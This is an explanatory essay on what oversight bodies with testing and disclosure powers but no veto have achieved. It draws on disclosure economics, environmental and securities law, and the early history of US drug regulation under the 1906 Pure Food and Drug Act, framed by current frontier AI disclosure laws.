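# What oversight bodies with testing powers but no veto have achieved

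## What can an oversight body do if it may test and publish but not stop a product?

Some public bodies can test a product, order its maker to test it or make the maker publish facts about it, but cannot keep it off the market even if they judge it unsafe. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes new cars into barriers and publishes scores, but a car with a poor score stays on sale. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes what factories report about their releases of toxic chemicals, but a factory with bad figures can stay open. Lawyers call such arrangements information-forcing because the rules make firms produce or publish information that they would otherwise not produce or would keep private.

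Regulation by disclosure has a long history in American law. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, traces it from early common-law duties of disclosure to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which made it a regulatory strategy in the 1930s, and then to the Toxics Release Inventory, the register of factory releases that Congress created in 1986. Much of its appeal is political, because it costs little, industry tolerates it, and both parties have supported it. Scholars disagree about how well it works, and the article concludes that it largely fails in environmental law.

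This question now matters for the regulation of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California requires their developers to disclose safety information, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that its law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three proposals in Congress that would let the federal government block dangerous models, but Senate talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

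### The range of powers

Testing power is legal authority to test a product or to order its maker to test it. A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish specified facts or to report them to an authority. A veto is legal authority to keep a product off the market, or to take it off, because the authority judges it unsafe or ineffective. These belong to a longer range, which starts with powers that leave every decision to the firm:

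1. Asking for information. An official writes to the firm, which can decline unless a statute lets the official compel an answer.
2. Requiring publication. The firm must release specified facts, as factories do for the Toxics Release Inventory.
3. Ordering tests. The firm must run a test, or pay a laboratory to run it, and hand over the result. The EPA has been able to order such tests on chemicals since 1976.
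4. Running tests. The authority tests the product itself, which takes staff, money and access to the product.
5. Recommending changes. The authority names a fault and proposes a remedy, and the firm or its regulator decides whether to adopt it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, works this way.
6. Ordering corrections. A corrective order obliges the firm to fix a named fault but stops short of a ban. Car recalls are the familiar example.
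7. Refusing or withdrawing a product. This is the veto, which the US Food and Drug Administration has held over new drugs since 1938.

The powers are ordered by legal force, which predicts little about their effect. A body can also use a stronger power without having the weaker ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private organisation funded by US insurers, crash-tests cars and publishes the scores, although it has no authority to make a manufacturer answer a letter. It can do this because anyone can buy a car. A tester who wants to examine a product before its release cannot simply buy it, and needs the maker's consent or a legal right of access.

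### Revealing, finding out and checking

People debating transparency often treat three different aims as one: making firms reveal what they know, making them find out what they do not know, and having someone else check.

Suppose a company sells a solvent and has an unpublished study linking it to liver damage. A disclosure mandate requires the company to release that study. If the company never ran a study, the mandate produces no data. It may even give the company a reason not to run one, since nobody can be made to publish a result that does not exist. To get the missing data, the authority must order a test or run its own. If the company runs the test under orders, outsiders still cannot tell whether it chose a low dose, a short trial or a compliant laboratory unless someone independent repeats the work or examines the raw data.

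Real programmes combine these aims in different proportions. The Toxics Release Inventory mainly makes firms disclose information, though a firm adding up its releases for the first time may also learn from the exercise. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* lists this kind of self-monitoring among the ways such rules might change behaviour. Securities law adds a check, because outside accountants audit a company's annual accounts. A chemical test rule creates new knowledge, but the manufacturer is responsible for producing it. When a government laboratory crashes a car, the same test produces the information and serves as the check, which is a large part of why crash scores are easier to trust than a company's report on itself.

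### Why pure cases are rare

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* counts a rule as information-forcing only if the rule imposes no further burden that depends "on the substance of these disclosures". This definition covers data that a firm submits solely for the public to read, but not data submitted to get a permit, because an official will use those data to decide whether to grant it.

Few oversight bodies are limited to testing and publishing. Most that lack a veto still have some narrower power. Some can enforce accurate disclosure. The SEC, for example, can suspend an incomplete or misleading filing, which delays a sale of new shares until the company corrects the document, but it cannot block the sale because the business looks like a poor investment. Others can act against the product itself. Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, federal officials could ask a court to seize a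 mislabelled medicine, but not a useless one with an accurate label.

Residual powers complicate the evidence. If a manufacturer redesigns a car after a bad crash score, it may have feared lost sales, or it may have feared that the agency which published the score would next open an inquiry into a defect. The two explanations have very different implications for a new body that could publish scores and do nothing else. Eight programmes, most of them American, supply the bulk of the evidence on bodies of this kind:

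| Case | Who tests or measures | Who sees the result | Residual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1906 to 1938 | Government chemists, on samples from the market | Courts, then the public through notices of finished cases | Seizure of adulterated or mislabelled drugs; prosecution |
| Securities, from 1933 | The company, with outside auditors | Investors and the public | Suspension of a faulty filing; penalties for fraud |
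| Toxic releases, from 1986 | The factory, by measurement or estimate | The public | Fines for failure to report |
| Car crash scores, from the late 1970s | A federal agency and, later, the insurers' institute | Car buyers | For the agency, recalls and separate minimum standards; for the institute, none |
| Cigarette tar and nicotine, from 1967 | A Federal Trade Commission laboratory, later an industry one | Smokers, through official tables and advertisements | Action against deceptive advertising |
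| Chemical test rules, from 1976 | The manufacturer, on the EPA's order | The EPA, and the public apart from trade secrets | A separate power to restrict a chemical, on proof of unreasonable risk |
| Accident investigation, from 1967 | NTSB investigators, with technical help from manufacturers | The public | Power to compel evidence; the Department of Transportation must answer recommendations |
| Frontier AI, US and UK | Developers, government institutes and private evaluators | Developers and governments, and the public in part | Penalties under some state laws for breach of disclosure duties |

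Chemicals fit this category imperfectly because the EPA has the legal power to restrict them. However, the law long required so much proof of harm that the agency seldom used that power, and a test order does not keep a chemical off the market while the test runs.

### Four tests of achievement

A body without a veto can succeed or fail at four successive steps. Someone has to run the tests, and someone has to publish the results or at least get them to people who can act on them. Firms then have to change their products or conduct, and harm has to decrease as a result.

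Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. An authority may have the power to test but rarely use it. It may publish incomplete or incorrect results, which *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* finds common in environmental reporting. A firm can game the measure, raising its score without improving what the score is meant to reflect. Even a real improvement may be too small, or affect too few people, to show up in injuries or deaths.

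Much of the disagreement over disclosure comes from people judging it at different steps. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that mandated disclosure regularly fails. In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, the law professor Richard Craswell (2013) objects that they never said what would count as success, and that every disclosure law fails if the bar is high enough. He distinguishes static disclosure, which helps buyers choose among the products already on sale, from dynamic disclosure, which gives sellers a reason to improve what they sell.

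A static disclosure works fully when the risk buyers perceive, *r*, equals the product's true risk, *s*. A dynamic disclosure requires only that buyers perceive changes in risk correctly, which Craswell writes as ∂*r*/∂*s* = 1: if the true risk falls by one unit, so does the perceived risk. Buyers who overestimate the danger of every car by the same amount still reward a manufacturer that makes its car safer.

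Food labels illustrate this. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cited a survey of 200 patients in which only 22% could work out the net carbohydrates in two slices of bread from the label. The economist Alan Mathios found that high-fat salad dressings lost market share faster after federal law required every brand to print its fat content. These findings are compatible because the survey tested people's understanding, while Mathios studied what the market offered and sold, but neither establishes that anyone became healthier.

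Fewer studies measure effects on harm, and their results often conflict. Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades, and one study linked the grades to a drop of as much as 20% in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Other researchers doubted how robust that result was, and Daniel Ho found essentially no benefit from grading in New York, San Diego and several other cities. Craswell leaves open whether the grades worked only in some places or the data are too poor to tell.

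### What would have happened anyway

Any claim that a regime changed firms or reduced harm depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the regime. Nobody can observe that directly, and comparing the years before and after the law instead can be badly misleading.

A hypothetical country counts 1,000 burns a year from portable heaters. After newspapers run stories about house fires, parliament requires manufacturers to publish safety tests, and two years later the count is 700. In a neighbouring country, newspapers run the same stories and parliament does nothing, but the count still falls to 750 from 1,000 because frightened households throw out their old heaters. If the first country would have followed the same path without its law, then the law prevented only 50 of the 300 burns a year it appears to have prevented, and public alarm prevented the rest.

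Disclosure laws are especially prone to this error. Craswell points out that legislators rarely pass one until the public is already worried, and a worried public changes its behaviour with or without a statute. Timing can help to separate the effect of the law from the effect of the worry. High-fat dressings were already slowly becoming less popular before Congress passed the labelling law in 1990. The steep decline began in 1994, when the requirements took effect, so the labels explain it better than a gradual rise in concern about diet does. Some other event in 1994 could still be responsible, although Craswell knew of no plausible candidate. Disclosure of tar and nicotine levels started and stopped several times between 1950 and 1964, while public attitudes to smoking moved steadily in one direction, so researchers can also compare years with and without disclosure.

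The heater example is a small case of difference-in-differences, the method behind much of the better evidence on information-forcing rules. The researcher takes the change in the group that the rule covers and subtracts the change in a similar group that it does not cover:

(700 − 1,000) − (750 − 1,000) = −300 + 250 = −50

The two groups can start at different levels, but the comparison assumes they would have moved in parallel without the law. Nobody can prove that, so researchers usually check whether they moved in parallel in the years before it. Spillovers can also distort the result. If manufacturers redesign their heaters because of the law and sell the new model in both countries, burns fall in the neighbouring country too, and the subtraction understates the law's effect. This problem is greater for products that firms sell in the same form everywhere.

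American cars became more fuel-efficient after the government began publishing fuel ratings, but Congress had also set fleet-wide standards and taxed inefficient models, so the ratings may account for only a small part of the improvement. Craswell argues that if they produced even 2% of it, that counts as a contribution. He is right, but this doesn't settle whether such a contribution justifies the cost of a programme.

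An event study uses share prices as a quicker signal. The researcher first estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, using a period without special news, and then compares the actual return with the expected one on the day of an event, such as a regulator publishing the company's emissions. If the shares usually match the market, and the market rises by 1% that day while the shares fall by 2%, the actual return is 3 percentage points below the expected return. For a company worth $1 billion, this means investors value it at about $30 million less than the market's movement would predict.

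The method works only if the news surprised investors and nothing else important happened to the company at the same time. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* observes that most academic studies of disclosure have concentrated on firms' market value because effects on it are the easiest to measure. A fall in the share price shows that investors expect the news to cost the company money. That is a reason to look for a change at the factory, but evidence of the change has to come from the factory's emissions.

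## Why would a firm change anything if no one can stop it?

A firm that faces no veto can keep selling its product after a bad test result. It has a reason to change anything only if it could lose customers or capital, be sued, or face stricter rules later as a result. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers alone can pressure firms this way, even where no law requires firms to disclose anything, because buyers can draw conclusions from a firm's silence.

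### Unravelling

If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they all sell at the same price, and the makers of the bad ones profit from keeping quiet. Economists call this the lemons problem. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the problem disappears if sellers can make statements that buyers can check. His example is a seller of closed boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. They can likewise conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers always assume the worst that fits the label, the seller does best by stating the true number.

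With several firms, the same reasoning applies in steps, and fewer firms stay silent at each step. In an invented example, five makers of cycle helmets have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each knows its own score.

1. While all five keep quiet, buyers treat every helmet as average, which means a score of 50. The makers of the two best helmets lose sales this way, so they publish.
2. The three silent helmets now average 30. The maker of the helmet that scores 50 publishes.
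3. The last two average 20, so the maker of the helmet that scores 30 publishes as well.
4. Only the worst maker is still silent, and buyers can work out why.

Unravelling could improve products as well as inform buyers, because a maker who cannot hide a low score has a reason to raise it. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models the same unravelling with a salesman who has several pieces of data and can withhold but not falsify them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman then reveals everything that matters. Grossman concluded that a disclosure law adds nothing where disclosure is free, though he urged "extreme caution" about applying this where disclosure is costly.

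Most of the products that regulators worry about violate at least one of the assumptions. Buyers must be able to check a seller's claims. Anyone can count apples, but Grossman notes that a patient might need four years of medical school to verify a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers. Buyers must also know that there is something to ask about. A house can have so many possible defects that a buyer doesn't know which questions to ask, and Grossman thought broad disclosure laws were presumably meant to solve this problem. He doubted that they solved it well, because a seller who fears being sued over an omission will bury the important facts in irrelevant ones.

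Buyers also have limited attention. Milgrom worked out a version in which the salesman has *N* facts but the buyer can take in only *k* of them, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the *k* most favourable. So a firm with forty test results and customers who will read three can choose its best three, and even a sceptical customer learns only that the other thirty-seven are no better.

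Sellers can get round some of these difficulties with a warranty. A car's build quality is hard to describe, but everyone can see when the car breaks down, so buyers have reason to suspect a car sold with less than full cover. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not use warranties more. However, a warranty protects only the customer, and so does unravelling, because it works entirely through what customers will pay. Someone who lives downwind of a factory and never buys its products cannot put pressure on it by refusing to pay full price.

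### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Grossman also assumed that every seller knows the quality of its own product. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) dropped that assumption in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, and in their model the unravelling stopped partway.

Suppose the helmet market also has five makers who have never tested, and all anyone knows is that their helmets score 50 on average. The makers of the helmets that score 90, 70 and 50 still publish. That leaves seven silent makers with an average of about 41, so the maker of the helmet that scores 30 would now lose by publishing. Buyers overrate the two bad helmets and underrate the five untested ones. The untested makers would like to prove that they have no test results to hide, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can certify that a firm does not know something.

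A duty to disclose test results makes the two bad scores public and lets buyers infer that any firm still silent has not tested. But it also makes testing riskier for firms, because without the duty they can advertise a good result and hide a bad one.

Suppose a firm would earn 100 million if buyers knew its product was safe and 20 million if they knew it was dangerous, with even odds. If buyers knew only the average risk, it would earn 55 million. Under a duty to disclose, a firm that tests earns 60 million on average, so the test is worth 5 million to it. In Polinsky and Shavell's notation, where π(*h*) is the firm's profit when buyers expect harm *h*, this value is

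E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]) = 60 − 55 = 5

If firms don't have to disclose test results, buyers suspect those that stay silent, so a silent firm earns less than 55 million, say 45 million. A good result raises profit to 100 million, and a bad one leaves it at 45 million because the firm doesn't disclose it. The result is good half the time, so the test is worth ½ × (100 − 45) = 27.5 million. A firm whose test costs 10 million will therefore run it if disclosure is voluntary, but not if it is compulsory.

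Polinsky and Shavell prove that compulsory disclosure always lowers the value of testing in their model, but not that it leaves the public worse off. Buyers gain from seeing the bad results but lose the good results of tests that firms no longer run, and either effect can be larger. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which one is. Their article is pure theory and contains no estimate of how many tests real disclosure laws have discouraged.

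One proposed remedy is for the government to control what firms test. Requiring disclosure would plainly be desirable if a government could also decide perfectly what firms investigate, but regulators know too little to do that, and the rules they write are narrow. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the cables last. Mattress manufacturers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to find out whether the smoke is toxic. A body that can compel disclosure therefore also needs the power to order tests, and it has to keep adding new ones, because firms still have a reason not to investigate anything the required tests don't cover. A body that does its own testing avoids this problem, as long as it thinks of the right tests.

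### How much exposure has to cost

Once a firm knows about a flaw, its decision can be put as a simple sum. In this invented case, a fix costs 5 million. If outsiders discover the flaw, the firm will lose 40 million in sales and legal claims. Let *p* be the firm's own estimate of the chance that they will. Leaving the flaw alone costs *p* × 40 million on average, so the fix pays only if

*p* × 40 > 5, that is, *p* > 12.5%

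If a tester examines one product in ten and always finds the flaw, and nobody else is looking, then *p*, the chance that the flaw is found, is 10% and the firm does nothing. If the tester examines one in five, *p* rises to 20% and the firm repairs the flaw before any test takes place. A modest testing programme can therefore change products it never examines, but only if it raises *p* past the threshold at which the firm acts.

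Suppose the flaw harms people who neither buy the product nor own shares in the firm, and exposure would cost the firm only 3 million in bad publicity. Even certain exposure is cheaper than the fix, so the firm never makes it, however many products the tester examines. Only a higher cost of exposure can change the outcome. If the firm also expected to pay 20 million in damages, exposure would cost it 23 million and the threshold would be about 22%. Pollution often follows this pattern, and some of the harms people fear from AI may too.

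The sum leaves out conscience and assumes that managers estimate *p* sensibly. It also shows that counting tests or published reports is a poor way to judge an oversight body, because doubling the number of tests matters a great deal to a firm near its threshold and not at all to one that can easily withstand exposure.

### Who can make a bad result expensive

The most obvious pressure comes from buyers, who can punish a firm quickly if the danger is to themselves, the result is easy to understand and a safer alternative is on sale. In the best-known case, manufacturers redesigned cars after crash tests. But buyers can also ignore a warning they see every day, as Californians often do with the notices about cancer-causing chemicals that Proposition 65, a state law, requires.

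Investors who don't care about safety may still sell a firm's shares after a bad result if they expect it to bring fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Share prices have fallen on news of high toxic emissions, and many investors are professionals who look for such news. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* quotes the legal scholar Paula Dalley, who attributes the success of securities disclosure to this setting, in which people seek advice and try hard to be rational. Few households search as hard for data on the local chemical plant.

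A common scale also lets managers compare their firm with its rivals. A manager who thought the firm's record was normal may find it near the bottom of a table, and a competitor near the top can advertise the difference. Measurement can also prompt changes without any comparison to rivals. A plant that adds up its solvent losses for the first time may discover that it is paying for chemicals that evaporate. The repair then saves money, so the firm may make it even if no outsider sees the figure.

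Employees can in principle refuse to work for a dangerous firm. But Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) write in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that labels on hazardous substances in American workplaces had little effect, partly because workers had few other job options and little power to change their working conditions.

The remaining routes are legal. People harmed by a product can use a published result to show what caused the harm and who knew about it. A regulator with powers the testing body lacks can open its own case. Legislators can cite a run of bad results when they write stricter rules, and a firm may improve early to avoid those rules. These routes matter most when a product harms people who don't buy it, because a court or regulator can make the firm pay for damage its customers would never notice.

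*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* concludes from its case studies that persuasion and market pressure do not drive changes in environmental behaviour, and that disclosure rules show most promise where the information feeds into a legal mechanism. That finding fits pollution, where most victims are not the polluter's customers, but it would be rash to apply it to cars, because buyers are themselves at risk in an unsafe car.

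Some forms of liability can also weaken a firm's incentive to avoid testing. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that voluntary and compulsory disclosure then have the same effect, because buyers expect full compensation and stop caring about the risk, while the firm still wants to know the risk to set its price. If the firm is liable only for carelessness, it again has an incentive not to test.

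### The action cycle

Fung and colleagues studied eight American disclosure systems and described an "action cycle" that all of them need in order to work. A rule makes a firm publish new information. Users notice the information, weigh it, and act differently. The firm notices the change in their behavior, weighs it, and responds. The cycle can break at any point, and breaks on the firm's side get too little attention.

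Users need information that is worth having, easy to understand and available when they make the decision. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions. A report on a school's results often fails the third, because it isn't available at the estate agent's office, where parents choose which school district to live in. The US Institute of Medicine reported in 1999 that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. But Fung and colleagues judge that state laws requiring hospitals to disclose errors achieved little, because errors are hard to define and often have few witnesses, and because patients who can choose a hospital do so on their doctors' advice.

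The firm in turn has to understand why its customers' choices have changed. A cereal manufacturer whose sugary brands are losing sales may blame a rival's advertising instead of the label. The firm also has to be able to respond. Car manufacturers took three or four years to design a new model when Fung and colleagues were writing, so they could not change the cars in the showroom in the same year as a poor rollover score.

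Some firms change their products before users react. American food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory, apparently because they were anticipating how shoppers would respond. In the earlier sum, they raised their estimate of *p* when they saw the law coming. Such early changes make the effect of a disclosure law harder to measure, since they happen before a researcher would start counting.

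Fung and colleagues distinguish having effects from being effective. If shoppers use a label to choose biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat, the label has an effect but does nothing to reduce heart disease, which was one of the reasons for the law. Their example of a highly effective system was restaurant grading in Los Angeles, which is now disputed.

### The case against mandated disclosure

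The sharpest critics of disclosure think the cycle almost never completes. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that require disclosure. They also reviewed the research on whether such mandates work, and concluded that failure is inherent in the method. They argue that success requires an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, by the firms that disclose and by the people who are supposed to read the disclosures.

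Much of their argument is about those readers, and *TMI?* (Bubb 2015), a review of their later book, recounts some of the evidence. A typical American mortgage closing involves 49 separate disclosure documents. In one study, half of the patients wanted their doctor to decide on treatment. Richard Posner, one of the country's best-known judges, admitted to signing home loan papers without reading them. Each new notice also takes attention away from the others, so a disclosure that might work alone can fail when there are many.

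Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". They do not expect better drafting to help, because they argue that a short form does not make a complex loan simple. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968, simplified it in 1980 because borrowers could not follow the disclosures, and heard the same complaints again after the financial crisis. Their most serious charge for anyone designing an oversight body is that disclosure can crowd out better regulation by letting legislators feel that they have dealt with a problem.

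This is a strong case against leaving ordinary people to protect themselves by reading, and the paper limits it to that target more carefully than its slogans suggest. It defines the method it attacks as a standard disclosure that gives an individual what a lawmaker thinks that person needs to choose wisely, and it says explicitly that information can help people decide. The definition does not cover an engineer at a rival company who studies a crash report, or an official who uses a factory's figures to choose which site to inspect.

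Craswell calls the claim that disclosure almost never works "far too broad", partly because disclosure can change how sellers behave over time. Bubb describes a study of Starbucks after the chain had to post calorie counts. The average purchase had 6% fewer calories, although a survey found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of the counts. More customers did mention calories, health or nutrition when explaining what they had bought. Bubb accepts much of the critique of disclosure but rejects a general presumption against it, and wants researchers to find out which disclosures work.

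A long chain of steps between publication and a firm's response matters less if there are several such chains. Suppose a chain has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With three independent chains, say through buyers, investors and courts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Real chains are not independent, because all of them fail if the published figure is wrong, so the true gain is smaller. Even so, an argument that counts only the obstacles on the consumer's route underestimates the chance that the firm will respond.

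When disclosure relies on experts and officials to act on it, the public may gain little. *Full Disclosure* (2009), a book on eighteen disclosure policies, finds that the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is meant for, and urges governments to design it around ordinary citizens. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* adds that such rules can widen inequality, since small groups of sophisticated users learn a great deal while the communities near the pollution gain little. A technical report can still change a product if one of its few readers can sue, prosecute or sell the firm's shares, but people living near a polluting plant then depend on that reader's interests matching their own.

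## What did drug regulation achieve before regulators could refuse a drug?

From 1907 to 1938, US officials could test a medicine once it was on sale and take its maker to court over the label, but they could not stop an American company from launching a new one. Before 1907, makers of patent medicines, which were branded remedies sold without a prescription, kept their formulas secret, and many contained opium, cocaine or alcohol. Prescribed drugs were unreliable too. Swann (2005), in *The Formation and Early Work of the Drug Laboratory*, reports that when the American Pharmaceutical Association checked samples of belladonna leaf, three quarters fell below the official standard for the active ingredient.

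### The powers of the Bureau of Chemistry

The Bureau of Chemistry, part of the Department of Agriculture, was responsible for enforcing the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. The Bureau's regulatory arm became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1930. Harvey Wiley, the chemist who ran the Bureau, had campaigned for the law for years. According to *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018), he expected that chemists would find violations by testing products and that offenders would change their practices once someone explained the results to them.

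Under the *Pure food act* (1906), the Bureau examined samples of drugs that had crossed a state line. If a sample looked adulterated or mislabelled, the Secretary of Agriculture notified the person it came from and offered a hearing. If the Secretary still found a violation after the hearing, he sent the analysis to a federal prosecutor, who had to start proceedings without delay. A court could fine a first offender up to $200 or impose up to a year in jail, and it could have the goods seized and destroyed. The government published a notice only after the court ruled, so the public got no warning when a sample failed a test.

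The label had to state the quantity of any of eleven substances in the drug, among them alcohol, opium, morphine, heroin, cocaine, cannabis and acetanilide, a cheap drug for headaches and fever. Makers could keep the rest of the formula secret. Nothing on the label could be "false or misleading in any particular". A drug listed in the official pharmacopoeia had to meet its standard, but a maker could sell a weaker version if the label said so.

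Congress granted a veto only over imported drugs, not over those made by American manufacturers. Officials could turn back an imported drug at the port if it was dangerous or mislabelled.

The Bureau used its powers often, though on a small scale. It had 28 inspectors in June 1907 and 39 a year later to cover all the food and drugs in interstate trade. Swann reports that from 1909 to 1910 its drug inspection laboratory examined more than 900 samples from interstate commerce and more than 1,200 from imports. The laboratory recommended 115 for prosecution, about 5%, and few of those reached court. *How Chemists Pushed for Consumer Protection* (Swann 2006) reports that over the life of the act the government published more than 31,000 notices of action against illegal products and won most contested cases. That total includes food, which Wiley considered the greater danger. After he resigned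 in 1912, the Bureau paid more attention to drugs, and the FDA's history *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement* records that drug seizures increased in the 1920s and 1930s.

### What makers took out of the bottle

The labelling rule most clearly affected formulas. *Secret Remedies and Branded Products—III* (1908), part of a series in the British journal *The Hospital*, describes a well-known fever remedy that had contained acetanilide. Once American law required the label to state the amount of acetanilide, the maker switched to acetphenetidine, a close chemical relative. The change may not have helped patients, since doctors later linked acetphenetidine to kidney disease.

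The next article, *Secret Remedies and Branded Products—IV* (1908), reports that many manufacturers changed their products completely but kept the same medical claims. This had already happened in Britain, after a court ruled that remedies containing morphine must carry the word "poison". The maker of a lung cure removed the morphine, its only active ingredient, and went on selling the product as a lung cure with great success. In both countries the labelling rule gave makers a reason to remove a dangerous substance, but not to stop promising a cure.

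The British series also contains something close to a comparison group. American makers who had changed a formula at home had no duty to change the version they shipped to Britain, and according to the series, they went on misleading British doctors about its contents. If the exports did keep the old formula, public alarm or a change of heart cannot easily explain the change at home, because the same firms behaved differently where the law was different. However, the series campaigned for a British law, and it names few products and gives no counts.

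It also repeats an American chemist's story about a catarrh powder that was nothing but washing soda, worth two or three cents a pound. State officials had been unable to act against the maker, a reputable company, but it withdrew the powder when the federal law took effect. The chemist guessed that the company did not want to disclose the ingredient. But washing soda was not one of the eleven substances the act required it to disclose. If the law was the reason for the withdrawal, the company more likely feared prosecution for a misleading label.

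Some makers used the new rule in their advertising. A newspaper notice for Chamberlain's Cough Remedy said the label proved the product was free of opium and other habit-forming drugs, because the law would have required it to list them. This is Grossman's unravelling, supported by a statute. Once leaving a drug off the label meant that the product didn't contain it, sellers of products without such drugs could profit by pointing this out.

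### How far opiate sales fell

The most quoted figure for the act's success is an estimate that sales of patent medicines containing opiates fell by one third. It is usually credited to the historian David Musto's book *The American Disease*, but people who repeat it seldom give the years it covers or explain how it was calculated. It is also unclear whether customers bought fewer of these medicines or makers removed the opiates. If a maker took the opium out of a syrup and sold just as many bottles, sales of opiate medicines would fall by that number even if no customer had read a label.

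The law was also only one of several pressures on these products. *Collier's* magazine had attacked patent medicines in a ten-part series that ended months before Congress acted. The U.S. National Library of Medicine describes a campaign by newspapers, magazines and the American Medical Association against the opiate syrups that parents gave to crying babies, and a pledge by druggists to stop selling them over the counter. Consumers Union's *The Pure Food and Drugs Act* (1972) cites evidence of a modest decline in opiate addiction between the 1890s and 1914, so the decline began well before the law required labels. A fall in sales after 1906 is plausible, but the one-third figure is too weak to show how much of it the law caused.

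*Habit-Forming Drugs in Proprietary Medicines* (1916) summarises a review of 1,108 branded remedies that were on the market before the Harrison Act of 1914 put opiates and cocaine under federal control. None contained cocaine. About 70 contained opium or a related drug, including 42 cough and diarrhoea mixtures and four soothing syrups or powders for children. The reviewers relied on the labels, and without a matching count from before 1906 we cannot tell how much had changed. The best-known soothing syrup, Mrs. Winslow's, stayed on sale until the 1930s, although legislation and lawsuits reduced its morphine over the decades, according to the University of St. Augustine for Health Sciences' *Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup*.

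Under the Pure Food and Drug Act, no agency could approve or refuse patent medicines, and their makers were still winning court cases in the 1930s. Popular accounts overstate what the law achieved. *The Pure Food and Drug Act*, on a drug-policy website, claims that the law put patent medicine makers out of business, partly because a new federal agency tested their remedies and refused to approve them.

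### Fines, and help for honest firms

Fines were often not much more than $50. The washing-soda powder sold to druggists at $8 a dozen, so its maker could have covered a $50 fine with the revenue from 75 boxes and the maximum fine for a first offense with the revenue from 300. Swann quotes a chief chemist who complained that some companies broke the law repeatedly and treated the penalties as "in the nature of a license fee". Losing a large shipment to a seizure could cost more, but a court could return the goods if the owner paid the costs and posted a bond promising not to sell them illegally.

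The economist Marc Law argues in *How do Regulators Regulate?* (2006) that because the agency could deter so little, it enforced the act effectively only where it could offer firms something in return for compliance. It could offer them proof of quality and technical advice.

Shoppers could not judge the contents of a can of Gulf coast shrimp, so a careful packer had trouble charging more than a careless one. Under a 1934 amendment, packers who worked under FDA supervision stamped their product "Production supervised by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration". The agency's scientists also helped manufacturers of canned goods, poultry products and food colourings improve their products. Law and Libecap (2006), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, conclude that the quality of many foods rose as a result. Law and Libecap cite histories of particular programmes, and add that few scholars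 had examined the act's effects systematically.

An honest certificate could not help the seller of a useless cancer cure, and chemists could not help him improve the product. According to Law and Libecap, this is why the agency never successfully regulated patent medicines, the trade that had aroused public demand for the law.

Some sellers cited the act in their advertisements in ways that suggested government approval. *A Brief History of Drug Advertising and Regulation*, by the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, reproduces an advertisement for Dr. J. O. Lambert's Syrup of Pine Tar, "guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act". A customer could easily take this for official approval, but the guaranty was the manufacturer's own signed statement that the goods were legal, which protected the druggist from prosecution.

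### False cures and proof of fraud

In 1911, the Supreme Court narrowed the ban on false labels, which had seemed broad enough to cover fake cures. In *United States v. Johnson*, a case about drugs sold as a treatment for cancer, the Court held that the ban applied to false statements about a drug's ingredients but not to false promises about what the drug would do. As Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part I* (2024) explains, a company could go on selling a cure-all as long as it described the contents accurately. The Court reasoned in part that medical knowledge was too uncertain for the government to police. President William Howard Taft protested that the ruling put more than 150 pending cases in doubt.

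Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which prohibited "false and fraudulent" claims of healing power. The word "fraudulent" made prosecution harder, because prosecutors now had to prove that the seller had meant to deceive as well as that the claim was untrue, though they could infer intent from the circumstances.

A shirt salesman sold Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a diabetes treatment that needed no injections, when doctors already had insulin. The FDA showed in court that diabetics who relied on Banbar were dying, but it lost because it could not prove fraud. The law thus protected any seller who believed in his remedy, or appeared to.

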